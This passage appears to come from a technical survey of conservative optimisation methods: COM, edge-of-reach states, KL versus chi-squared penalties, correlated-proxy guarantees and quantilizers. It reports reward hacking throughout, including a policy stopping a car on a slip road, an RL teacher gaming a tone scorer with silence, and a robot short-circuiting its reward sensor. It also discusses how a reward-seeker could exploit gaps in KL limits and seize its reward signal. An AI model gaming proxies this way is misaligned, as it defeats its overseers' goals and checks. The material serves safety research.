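Trabucco and colleagues varied the number of search steps. Designs from the COM kept their quality as the search continued, while designs from an ordinary model soon got worse. This is good evidence about longer searches of the same kind, but not about other kinds of search. ReBRAC-v2 also searches harder in use than in training, by drawing 32 candidate actions and improving each with two gradient steps. Each step is only 0.01 long, so the search stays close to the actions the policy proposed.

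The guarantee also holds only on average. Suppose 100 searches end at equally good designs, and the model underrates 90 of them by 3 units and overrates the other ten by 5. The predictions are 2.2 units too low on average, which satisfies the theorem. But the design with the highest predicted score is one of the ten overrated ones, so choosing the top scorer from many searches brings back the optimiser's curse.

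Developers can repeat the training with any new search they plan to use, which requires only computing time. But repeatedly lowering the scores of unfamiliar designs doesn't teach the model which of them are good.

### Low value is not the same as predicted harm

The COM loss depends only on the total score. Suppose a plan has a predicted benefit of 8 and a predicted harm of 0, but its true harm is 20. Training might lower its score from 8 to 3 by cutting the predicted benefit to 3 and leaving the predicted harm at 0. A rule that rejects plans with a predicted harm above 5 would still accept this plan, and the search would choose it if no other plan scored above 3.

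To make the search cautious about a particular harm, developers would have to reverse the signs in the loss for that harm's predictor, so that training raises the predicted harm of actions the search finds and lowers it for recorded actions. The feasibility-aware harm predictor described earlier does something similar. Each kind of harm needs its own term, because a predictor could satisfy a loss on total harm by overestimating minor delays while still failing to predict deaths.

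Lowering the total can work even against harms for which the model has no variable. A model that can't represent a person trapped under a car can still learn to give low values to manoeuvres unlike those in its records. But the size of the reduction doesn't depend on how bad the unseen harm is. With τ = 0.5, the search's designs may still score half a unit above recorded ones on average, whether the hidden harm is trivial or catastrophic. The assumption that similar designs have similar values is also doubtful for severe harms. Narrowing a bridge and closing it are similar designs, for example, but closing it can do far more harm.

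### Failures that remain with a perfect world model

Caution in the value predictor matters even if the world model makes no errors. Sims and colleagues studied methods like MOPO, which train a policy on short simulations in a learned world model and subtract a penalty for that model's uncertainty. Researchers usually explained the penalty as protecting the policy from the model's errors. If so, a perfect model should make the penalty unnecessary.

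The researchers replaced the learned model with the true dynamics of the simulated robots, which reduces every such penalty to zero. Scores fell by more than 80% on five of nine datasets. The table shows four of the nine, for a leading method called MOBILE and for the researchers' own method, RAVL.

| Robot and records | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
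| Walker, mediocre | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Hopper, mediocre | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mediocre and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Half-cheetah, mediocre | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |

The cause is the short length of the simulations. Developers start each one from a recorded situation and stop after k steps, to keep the learned model's errors from building up. Some situations can be reached only at step k, and Sims and colleagues call these *edge-of-reach* states. They appear in the training data as the result of an action (s′ in the formula for the target) but never as the starting point of one (s). The program therefore uses their estimated values to train earlier states but never corrects those estimates.

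If an edge state is worth 10 but the network estimates its value at 1,000, the state before it gets a target of about 990. The policy then heads for the edge, where it gets no feedback. Raising the network's estimate for one state can also raise its estimates for neighbouring states, so the values can keep growing. Exaggerated rewards from the world model can't explain this growth, because they would have had to be around 100 million, and the rewards in the simulations stayed below 10.

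To test the explanation, the researchers built a simple two-dimensional world with known dynamics and ran simulations of ten steps instead of the full 30. The policy improved at first, then began moving towards an arbitrary edge state regardless of the rewards. Supplying the correct values for edge states alone, which made up 0.4% of the states encountered, solved the problem. RAVL gets nearly the same result by training several value predictors and using the lowest estimate in each target. The predictors' estimates differed much more at edge states than elsewhere.

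MOPO's kind of penalty may thus have worked partly by accident. World models tend to be less certain far from the records, where most edge states also lie, so the penalty also kept policies away from those states. Sims and colleagues found that the two measures of uncertainty were correlated. They also note that world models for these benchmarks are already very accurate, so developers may need both kinds of caution where model errors are larger.

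The result limits what a better world model can achieve by itself. A planner that predicts a few steps ahead and then adds an estimated value for the final situation relies on two predictors. The self-driving planner switches to the value estimate after 1.6 seconds, and even perfect predictions up to that point would not reveal an error in the value it assigns to what comes after.

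## Penalising departure from a trusted policy

Another remedy leaves the predictor as it is and limits how far the search may move from a reference policy that people already trust. The system then maximises

predicted value − λ × distance from the reference policy

RLHF, for example, penalises a language model for moving away from the original model, which serves as the reference policy. If the reference policy almost never causes serious harm, a policy close to it should almost never do so either, although some measures of distance allow a large rise in the probability of a rare harm. The reference policy may also be an imperfect imitation of the people developers actually trust.

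### KL and chi-squared divergence

Let π₀(a) be the probability that the reference policy takes action a, and π(a) the probability that the new policy takes it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL = Σ π(a) × ln[ π(a) / π₀(a) ]

This is the average, over the actions that the new policy takes, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1:

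χ² = Σ π(a) × [ π(a) / π₀(a) ] − 1

The KL divergence and χ² are both zero if the policies are identical, and both are infinite if the new policy ever takes an action that the reference policy never takes. χ² grows much faster when the new policy favours actions that the reference policy rarely takes. If the new policy always takes an action that the reference policy takes once in 100 cases, the KL divergence is 4.6 and χ² is 99. If the reference policy takes that action once in a million cases, the KL divergence is 13.8 and χ² is 999,999.

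### How far best-of-N moves

The limit on best-of-N's KL divergence has a short derivation. For any response, let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower. If ties are negligible, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 for a single draw. For the best of N draws, its probability density is N × u^(N−1), because the other draws must all score lower. The density for a single draw is 1, so this is also the ratio in the formulas above. The average of ln u for the best draw is −1/N, which gives

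KL = ln N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N

For 100 candidates, this is 4.6 − 0.99, or about 3.6. The same method gives a χ² of (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), which is about 49 for 100 candidates.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the KL formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper limit. If a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, best-of-N is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference policy, however large N is. The formula is nearly exact when N draws are unlikely to include the same response twice. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the proof to cases where different responses can have the same score.

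Limiting KL also limits how much the average score can rise. Mroueh proves that if scores under the reference policy have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the rise is at most σ√(2 × KL). For 3.6 nats this is 2.7 standard deviations, compared with the 2.5 gained by taking the best of 100 normal draws. The same inequality limits how far the true value can fall, but only if the true values have equally light tails, a condition that a rare disaster would violate.

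Best-of-N also can't make any response more than N times as likely as it is under the reference policy, because the response has to appear among the N draws. If the reference policy causes some disaster once in a million cases, best-of-100 will cause it at most once in 10,000. Its KL divergence of 3.6 doesn't guarantee this, since another policy with the same KL divergence could cause the disaster 30% of the time. A policy with the same χ² divergence as best-of-100, which is 49, could cause it at most 0.7% of the time.

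The traffic example shows a similar difference. Suppose the reference policy picks plans at random from an unlimited supply, 1% of which are unusual. Each of the last two rows of the table describes the policy with the highest predicted value among those no further from the reference policy than best-of-100 is. The two rows use different measures of distance.

| Policy | Chance of an unusual plan | Average predicted value | Average true value |
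|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Best of 100 | 16% | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Best within a KL limit of 3.6 | 39% | 6.6 | −0.1 |
| Best within a χ² limit of 49 | 20% | 3.5 | 1.3 |

The KL limit lets the policy concentrate on the very few unusual plans with extreme predictions. The χ² limit makes this much harder.

Both divergences measure how rare a choice was under the reference policy, not how well it has been tested. A policy that always picks from the top-scoring 1% of familiar plans is about 4.6 nats from the reference policy, and so is one that always picks at random from the unusual plans. The first policy's choices have an average true value of 2.4, and the second's average −2. A penalty on distance therefore limits how strongly the system can search, but it discourages well-tested improvements along with untested ones.

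### Comparing actions and comparing the states they lead to

Developers can compare a new policy with a reference policy by the choices each makes in a given situation or by the situations each reaches. Small differences in choices can add up over many steps. Suppose a robot works in a room with a one-way exit. At each step, the reference policy has a 1% chance of leaving and the new policy has a 2% chance. The KL divergence between their choices is only 0.004 per step, but after 50 steps the chance that the robot has left is 64% under the new policy and 39% under the reference policy. If both chances are ten times smaller and there are ten times as many steps, the divergence per step is a tenth as large, but the outcome is almost the same. The total over the run is about 0.12 nats in both cases, so a limit on the total is harder to get around than a limit on the average per step.

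The alternative is to compare *occupancy*, which is the visit count from the theorem on reward hacking, scaled to add up to 1 across all states and actions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates the difference with a simulated insulin pump. A policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy looked similar when doses were compared, but the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. The paper also proves that, with few exceptions, penalties on the average difference in action choices cannot guarantee that a policy with a better penalised score is truly better than the reference. For a language model that gives a single response to each prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent.

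Comparing occupancy is still different from penalising changes to the world. *Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli studied in 2020, does the latter. It compares how well an agent could pursue various other goals after an action with how well it could have pursued them after doing nothing, and penalises a difference in either direction. If a city's engineers close a bridge every winter, a penalty on departing from their policy hardly discourages another winter closure, while a penalty on changing the world may discourage it every time. The reverse is true of an unusual signal timing that has little effect. A penalty on changing the world also depends on predicting what the action will change, so it can miss the same harms as the score.

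### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues assume that people choose a *proxy* reward because it tracks what they want under ordinary behaviour. In a simulation of a motorway with a few automated cars, higher average speed usually means shorter journeys. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. In the simulation, an automated car learned to stop on the slip road, which made the cars behind it wait indefinitely but kept traffic on the motorway moving fast.

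Let σ be the standard deviation of each reward under the reference policy, and let χ² compare the occupancies of the two policies. The main theorem is

(gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [ (gain in proxy reward)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a remainder with mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under that policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the reference policy. The remainder can therefore add at most √((1 − r²) × χ²) to the proxy's average, so any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

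Maximising the right-hand side means maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where

λ = σ_proxy × √(1 − r²)

For r = 0.9, λ is 0.44 times the proxy's standard deviation. For r = 0.5 it is 0.87 times, about twice as much.

The theorem also gives a limit for best-of-N. If the proxy scores are normally distributed and r = 0.9, it guarantees a true gain of at least 0.7 standard deviations for the best of ten candidates. It stops guaranteeing any gain at a little under 60 candidates, or at six if r = 0.5. Larger searches may still improve the true reward, but the correlation alone no longer ensures it.

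Developers have to estimate r from data, and rare harms make this seriously difficult. Suppose the proxy perfectly tracks everyday differences in true reward, which have a standard deviation of 1. But it misses a disaster that lowers true reward by a million units and occurs once in a million steps under the reference policy. The actual correlation is about 0.001. A sample of 10,000 steps would contain no disaster 99% of the time, so developers would usually measure a correlation of 1, and the formula would set the penalty to zero.

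The guarantee can also be too cautious. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both rewards but the lower bound never rises above zero. In such a case, a system that maximised the bound would only match the reference policy's performance.

#### Results in four environments

They tested the method on the motorway simulation and three other tasks. In the first, a policy set lockdown rules during a simulated pandemic, and the proxy left out the political consequences. In the second, a policy controlled insulin doses, and the proxy emphasised the cost of the insulin over the patient's health. In the third, they trained a language model with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward from five runs, where higher is better.

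| | Motorway (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 | 9.2 |
| Reference policy | −2.3 | −12.3 | −72.6 | 16.4 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.3 | −12.2 | −73.4 | 16.8 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.3 | −12.3 | −74.8 | 16.9 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.3 | −11.7 | −48.9 | same as actions |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.2 | −11.2 | −47.6 | same as actions |
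| Training on the true reward | −0.9 | −2.7 | −43.4 | not tried |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up much worse than the reference. All four penalties prevented most of the damage. Penalties on actions barely improved on the reference policy in the pandemic and insulin tasks, while penalties on occupancy clearly improved on it in the insulin task. The choice between KL and χ² mattered less. In the language model task, however, one of the five runs with a KL penalty still ended in reward hacking, and its responses beat the reference model's only 12% of the time, compared with 52% for the worst run with a χ² penalty.

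These results are for the best of several penalty weights, which the researchers identified using the true reward. A developer without access to the true reward could easily choose a bad weight. On the motorway, a KL penalty on actions gave a reward of −1,330 with a weight of 0.00025, but −45,720 with a weight of 0.0001.

#### Preparing for the worst reward that fits

The χ² method trains against one proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every true reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy and train the policy to do well under the worst of them. If g is the gain in the proxy, in standard deviations, the gain in true reward under the worst case is

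r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

This is the best guarantee that the correlation alone can give. For best-of-10 with r = 0.9, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.71 to 0.79 standard deviations. But both formulas equal zero when g = √((1 − r²) × χ²), so they guarantee an improvement for exactly the same policies.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on the same tasks, with rewards rescaled so that the reference policy averages 0. The worst-case figures leave out states and actions that the reference policy never visits, because the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad.

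| | True reward: χ² method | True reward: worst-case method | Worst case: χ² method | Worst case: worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The worst-case method did far better on the measure it optimises, but it earned a quarter less true reward on the motorway and a third less with the language model. Its worst-case scores were negative in every task. Keeping the reference policy would have scored 0, so the training fell short of its objective each time.

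Part of the trouble is that nobody can calculate occupancy exactly in a large environment. Both methods instead train a second network to classify which policy a state and action came from, and estimate the divergence from its outputs. Liu and colleagues found that the original method had trained this network too little, so its motorway policy still sometimes entered situations that the reference policy never reached. Training the network more halved the time spent in those situations, but also lowered the true reward from 16.9 to 10.3.

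### When the reference policy is only an imitation

Developers rarely have an exact description of how trusted people behave, so they train a model to imitate those people and use that model as the reference policy. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that limiting KL divergence from such a model gives much less protection than it appears to.

The imitation may be very good on average and still give a small probability to something that the trusted person would never do. A new policy that takes this action equally often is at zero distance from the imitation and at an infinite distance from the person. The argument that a reward-seeking system would use such gaps has four steps:

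1. In a situation unlike any in its training data, a careful imitator can't be sure what the person would do, so it must give some probability to actions that the person would never take.

2. A system that seeks reward can adopt one of these behaviours. If the imitator gives the behaviour a probability of p, always following it has a KL cost of ln(1/p).

3. Behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward has a short description, because a program can find it by searching for whatever maximises reward.

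4. When the data don't settle the matter, a careful imitator gives more probability to simple behaviour than to complicated behaviour.

Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that might be producing the person's actions. A program of length L bits starts with a weight of 2^(−L). For any program that imitates the person well, there is another that behaves identically until some event first happens and then maximises reward. Until the event happens, the data fit both programs equally well. If the second program is Δ bits longer, its weight is therefore 2^(−Δ) times that of the first, and the penalty for switching to its behaviour is at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

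More data about the person's good behaviour doesn't change this ratio. It only means that more kinds of event have already happened, so the simplest event that has not yet happened takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem shows that a policy with high reward and low KL divergence from the trusted policy exists, but training may not find it. The size of Δ also matters. If the extra program took 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats. A system limited to 20 nats over its whole life might be unable to make the switch, while one allowed an average of 10 nats an hour could make it after three days. The third step is most worrying when a capable system could get the maximum reward by taking control of the reward signal, and less so when high reward requires doing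 the task well.

#### The silent teacher

They tested parts of the argument with the language model Mixtral. One copy played a student in a conversation, and a second system, trained by reinforcement learning, played the teacher. The teacher received more reward when a separate model rated the tone of the student's replies as more positive. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and the teacher had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens.

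The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then usually said nothing either. The scoring model gave empty replies a neutral score of 0.5 out of 1. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns. Once the conversation contained several empty messages, Mixtral assigned a high probability to more of them, so staying silent added very little divergence. With 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation.

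Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original Mixtral teacher above the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and above the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. Making conversations longer with the same total budget lowered the average divergence per token but didn't weaken the effect. Empty messages were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Developers therefore need to check the total divergence, as in the example of the robot and the one-way exit.

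A policy that departs from the reference policy by 10 nats can always do something that the reference policy does once in 22,000 cases. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence, so the trained teacher is probably further from real teachers than from Mixtral. The experiment supports the steps about imitators and simple behaviour, but it doesn't test the third step, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, and the result was unhelpful but not dangerous. Mixtral had also learned from all kinds of text, not from a chosen group of trusted teachers.

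A χ² penalty would discourage this kind of switch much more strongly. For a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 22,000, √χ² is about 148. With r = 0.9, the proxy reward would have to rise by 65 standard deviations to offset the penalty. The penalty still measures distance from the imitation, so it would remain small for a harmful behaviour to which the imitation gives a fairly high probability.

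#### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitation with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person, selected by the same rule as in Bengio and colleagues' bound on the probability of harm, and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns. Suppose three models of a driver give braking probabilities of 70%, 60% and 50%, and driving on 30%, 40% and 50%. The pessimistic imitation gives braking 50% and driving on 30%. In the remaining 20% of cases, it asks a person what to do.

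If one of the models is correct, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would, so any policy within a KL limit of the imitator is within the same limit of the person. If the person would never take some action, the imitator gives it zero probability too, and no finite KL limit allows it. Requests for help also become rarer, because the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum. A system that asked with probability at least 10% at every step would add at least 0.001 to this sum each time, so it can't do so forever.

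Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a realistic system, and Cohen and colleagues have not tested it as a reference policy. An ensemble of imitators could approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because all the imitators might overlook the same possibility. The method also needs people available to answer, and it may prevent a system from acting much better than the people it imitates.

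### Whether a conservative start can make things worse

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that staying closer to a reference policy in early training led to more reward hacking later. They trained a language model with direct preference optimisation at three values of β, the setting that controls how strongly training holds the model to its reference. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of three reward models and measured true performance by accuracy on school mathematics questions. To measure reward hacking, they added up how far growth in the proxy reward exceeded growth in accuracy. The total was 31.1 for the lowest β, 43.0 for the middle and 145.8 for the highest.

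The paper attributes this to conservative training making responses less varied, which leads the reward models to disagree more and gives later training more errors to exploit. This is possible, but the evidence for it is weak. Three settings can be ranked in six ways, so chance alone would produce this order a sixth of the time. The paper nevertheless reports the trend as significant, with p < 0.05 in one place and p = 0.0000 in another.

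The measurements also don't fit the explanation well. Entropy, which measures how varied the model's word choices are, was between 0.81 and 0.82 for all three versions. The paper states that entropy falls as β rises, but the proof in its appendix has the opposite result. The reward models disagreed more at higher β, with an average spread of 2.09 against 1.80, although the responses were slightly closer to those models' training data.

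The measure of hacking also has problems. It divides each reward by its starting value, which gives enormous numbers if that value is near zero. In the run with the lowest β, the gap reached −3 million. A negative gap means that accuracy grew more than the proxy, which is the opposite of reward hacking. Negative gaps are left out of the total. The penalty in later training also increased with β, so the three runs differed in more than their starting points. A fair test would need more values of β, repeated runs and the same later penalty in every run.

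## Choosing at random among the better actions

Under most distance penalties, a high enough score can make a rare action almost certain. A *quantilizer* instead sets a fixed limit on how much more likely any action can become. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, describes a quantilizer based on human behaviour as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

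### The rule and its bound

A quantilizer uses a reference policy, such as a model of what people usually do, and a fraction q. It ranks actions by score and keeps the top ones whose probabilities under the reference policy add up to q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to those probabilities. If q is 1, it behaves like the reference policy. As q approaches zero, it approaches a maximiser limited to actions that the reference policy might take. To approximate a quantilizer with q = 1%, a program can draw 1,000 actions from the reference policy and pick at random among the ten that score highest.

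Let π₀(a) be the probability of action a under the reference policy and π(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The kept actions have a total probability of q, so dividing each of their probabilities by q makes them add up to 1. The discarded actions get zero. For every action, therefore,

π(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, which is the same as its optimism (score minus true value). If hidden costs are never negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

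Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ π₀(a) c(a)

The expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the reference policy, and nobody has to know which actions carry the cost.

### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

If a rule multiplies one action's original probability by more than 1/q, and all the hidden harm lies on that action, expected harm also rises by more than a factor of 1/q. So to keep the rise within a factor of 1/q for every possible pattern of harms, a rule must not multiply any action's probability by more than 1/q. Under that limit, a quantilizer gets the highest average score, because it gives the best action as much probability as allowed, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

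A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this the important part of Taylor's work, because RLHF also keeps a policy close to a reference. Best-of-100 and a quantilizer with q = 1% both make any action at most 100 times as likely as it is under the reference. Best-of-100 raises the probability of nearly all of the top 1% of actions by less than that, so its average score is slightly lower.

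It might seem simpler to subtract a penalty for rarity from each action's score and take the action with the highest total:

score(a) − λ × log(1/π₀(a))

A program that always takes the single highest-scoring action has no such bound on its hidden harm. If the reference policy took that action once in a million cases, it is now a million times as likely. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the problem is worst for continuous actions such as steering angles. Any exact angle has zero probability under the reference policy, so there is no limit on the hidden harm from always choosing one angle.

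### The traffic plans with a random choice

In the traffic example, the reference policy picks each of the 10,000 plans with equal probability. With q = 1%, the computer chooses at random among the 100 plans with the highest predicted values.

| q | Plans kept | Share unusual | Average predicted value | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 2.5% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
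| 1% | 100 | 18% | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 93% | 6.9 | −1.3 |
| 0.01% (the maximiser) | 1 | nearly 100% | 10.8 | −1.5 |

About 18 of the top 100 plans are unusual, compared with 1% of the whole pool. Under the ceiling, all 100 could have been unusual. The quantilizer's choice has an average true value of 1.7, much better than the maximiser's −1.5 but only half of the 3.4 available from the best familiar plan. Even when the quantilizer picks a familiar plan, the average is only 2.4, because it chooses at random among the top 100.

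The guaranteed value is far below the actual one. If negative hidden costs count as zero, the average hidden cost over the whole pool is about 0.22. With q = 1%, the bound is 22 units, so the guaranteed true value is 3.5 − 22, or about −18. The best guarantee, about 0.6, comes from a q of around 30%. The actual average there is 1.0, compared with a peak of about 1.8 when q is between 2% and 3%. A developer who relied on the guarantee alone would therefore search less hard than is best here, though ignoring it could easily lead to searching too hard.

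A quantilizer can therefore fail because q is too large, which includes mediocre actions, or because q is too small, which leaves mostly harmful ones. Sometimes no value of q works because the score is faulty and only harmful actions do well on it. Choosing at random among all actions that score within some margin of the maximum would avoid mediocre actions but make harmful ones more likely. In the city, every plan within 10% of the top score is almost certainly unusual.

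Capping the score is more promising. If any predicted value above 3 counts as 3, about 52 plans tie for first place, and 16 of them are unusual. A random choice among the tied plans is worth 1.3 on average. The cap has about the same effect as a quantilizer with q = 0.5%, but setting it requires knowing how much benefit can be achieved safely.

The optimality result applies when developers know nothing about where the hidden harms lie. In this example, those harms are concentrated among the highest-scoring plans. If the computer discarded the top 100 plans and chose among the next 100, only about two of these would be unusual and their average true value would be 1.9, compared with 1.7 for the quantilizer with the same ceiling. But when high scores mostly reflect real value, this method discards the best actions.

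### Hidden benefits

The proof assumes that hidden effects can only be harmful. Suppose 10% of the reference policy's actions do 90 units of hidden harm and the other 90% do 10 units of hidden good. These effects average zero, so the reference policy seems safe. But a quantilizer with q = 10% might keep exactly the harmful tenth and do 90 units of harm every time.

Carey extends Taylor's bound to such cases. If the average hidden effect under the reference policy is no worse than −k, and no action has a hidden benefit greater than c, then

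average true value ≥ average score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

In the example, k = 0 and c = 10, so the last term is 90. A quantilizer still offers the best available guarantee if hidden benefits have a known limit, but not in two other cases that Carey analyses.

If no action does more than c units of hidden harm but hidden benefits have no limit, either maximising or imitating gives the best guarantee. The quantilizer might discard every action that has a hidden benefit, and every action it keeps might do the full c units of harm. A maximiser would lose the same c units but start from a higher score. An imitator takes every action as often as the reference policy does, so it can't lose more than k on average.

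If neither harms nor benefits have a limit, only imitation has any guarantee. An enormous hidden benefit from one action can balance an enormous hidden harm from another, and any change in the probabilities of choosing those actions can end that balance.

Which case applies depends on the task. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. This could happen if everyday actions have large long-term consequences, good and bad, that roughly cancel out across human behaviour. The assumption that plans have only modest hidden benefits seems reasonable for retiming traffic signals, but it is harder to defend for a system that runs an economy.

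### Whether the reference policy is safe

The bound is a multiple of the harm the reference policy does. If engineers choose a dangerous type of plan once in 50 cases, a quantilizer with q = 1% may choose it every time. If they choose it once in 10,000 cases, the quantilizer may still choose it 1% of the time, which may be too often if the result is a catastrophe.

A reference policy of random behaviour gives very little protection. Nearly all random motor commands would leave a coffee-making robot twitching on the floor, so q would have to be tiny before the robot made any coffee, and the ceiling on harm would then be too high to rule out much. The results on power-seeking in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) cover quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution. If the reference policy were instead the behaviour of people steering the robot by joystick,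 who might succeed half the time, a quantilizer with q = 25% would choose among their better attempts.

#### A maximiser with few bits of choice

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a maximiser limited to a few bits of output. Suppose the reference policy generates strategies at random, and any strategy with an n-bit description comes up about once in 2ⁿ draws. If q is at most that probability, everything the quantilizer keeps scores at least as well as the best n-bit strategy. Conversely, a maximiser could number a long list of random strategies and output the number of the first one in the top 2⁻ⁿ. That number would have about n bits. The two systems therefore score about equally well, to within a fixed number of bits. If a maximiser with 30 bits of output is dangerous, a quantilizer with q of one in a billion may be too.

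This is a good argument against combining a very small q with a random reference policy, but it is weaker when q is moderate and the reference policy is human behaviour. With q = 25%, the equivalent maximiser has two bits, enough to choose among four things that a person might have done. With q = 1%, it has 6.6 bits, enough to choose among about 100, which amounts to best-of-100. The equivalence therefore doesn't undermine the bound, but it shows that the safety comes from the reference policy and the size of q.

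#### Handing the task to a maximiser

A system that looks for any good enough action could build a maximiser, since that often gets good results. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will rarely do this if it would be very unusual under the reference policy. This reply works when the reference policy is human behaviour, as long as people rarely delegate to maximisers. It is weaker when the reference policy picks programs at random, because most of the top-scoring programs could be ones that create optimisers.

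A quantilizer that can modify itself also has a reason to remove its randomness, because the top-scoring action always scores at least as well as a random choice among good ones. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* proposes a generalised score that takes the worst case over a set of possible scores. Under such a score, a random choice can be better than any single action, so even a more capable system would have no reason to stop randomising.

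### Many choosers and many steps

The bound limits how much a single decision can raise an action's probability, so it may not prevent harm that depends on many systems making the same choice. Suppose that each of 100,000 drivers takes a certain side street with a probability of 0.1%, and that the street jams if more than 1,000 use it. About 100 drivers normally do, so it almost never jams. If every driver's navigation app is a quantilizer with q = 1%, each driver's probability of taking the street can rise to 10%. About 10,000 cars then use the street and jam it, even though each app stays within the bound.

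The same problem arises when a single system makes repeated decisions. Suppose a city has ten bridges and engineers decide about one bridge each week, with a 10% chance of closing it for the year. A single closure does little harm, but closing all ten would cut the city in two. The engineers would do this once in ten billion cases. If a quantilizer with q = 10% makes each decision separately and closures score well, it may be certain to close every bridge. Each decision can make a closure up to ten times as likely, so ten independent decisions can make closing all ten bridges up to ten billion times as likely.

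In the special case where the total harm is the sum of the harms at each step, separate decisions still raise the expected total by at most a factor of 1/q. The bridges don't fit this case, because nearly all the harm comes from the combination.

The city could instead quantilize once over complete ten-week plans. With q = 10%, the probability of closing all ten bridges would then be at most one in a billion. But a single choice among whole plans improves the score less than ten separate choices do. If the scores of the ten steps are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the single choice raises the total by 5.5 on average, and the separate choices raise it by 17.5.

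#### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy developed an intermediate approach in 2018. It assumes that a hidden penalty depends on the state of the world at each step, that later steps count for less, and that the average penalty under the reference policy is at most η. Kosoy proves that a policy has the best guarantee if it maximises

average reward − η × (largest ratio, over all states, of visits under the new policy to visits under the reference policy)

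This applies the quantilizer's ceiling to occupancy rather than to each decision. A policy that raises visits to some state from one in 1,000 to one in ten incurs a penalty of at least 100η. In the bridge example, the state can record which bridges are closed. The engineers almost never reach the state with all ten closed, so a policy that often reached it would have a very large ratio. If the state recorded only the latest decision, the method would miss this harm.

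The resulting policy may have to be random, unlike an ordinary optimal policy. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* shows how to find it by linear programming, a standard and fairly fast method of optimisation, so the calculation isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. The method requires a finite list of states, a correct model of how actions change them, and how often the reference policy visits each one. A planner with a learned world model has only estimates of the last two, and these may be least accurate for states the reference policy rarely reaches.

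### A guarantee when few states have wrong rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward may be wrong in some states. In one example, a house robot stands in the shower because water short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The paper first proves that if any pattern of errors is possible, no method can reduce the worst-case loss to less than half that of the worst possible method. The robot, for instance, can't tell whether the reward for showering or the reward for baking a cake is the false one.

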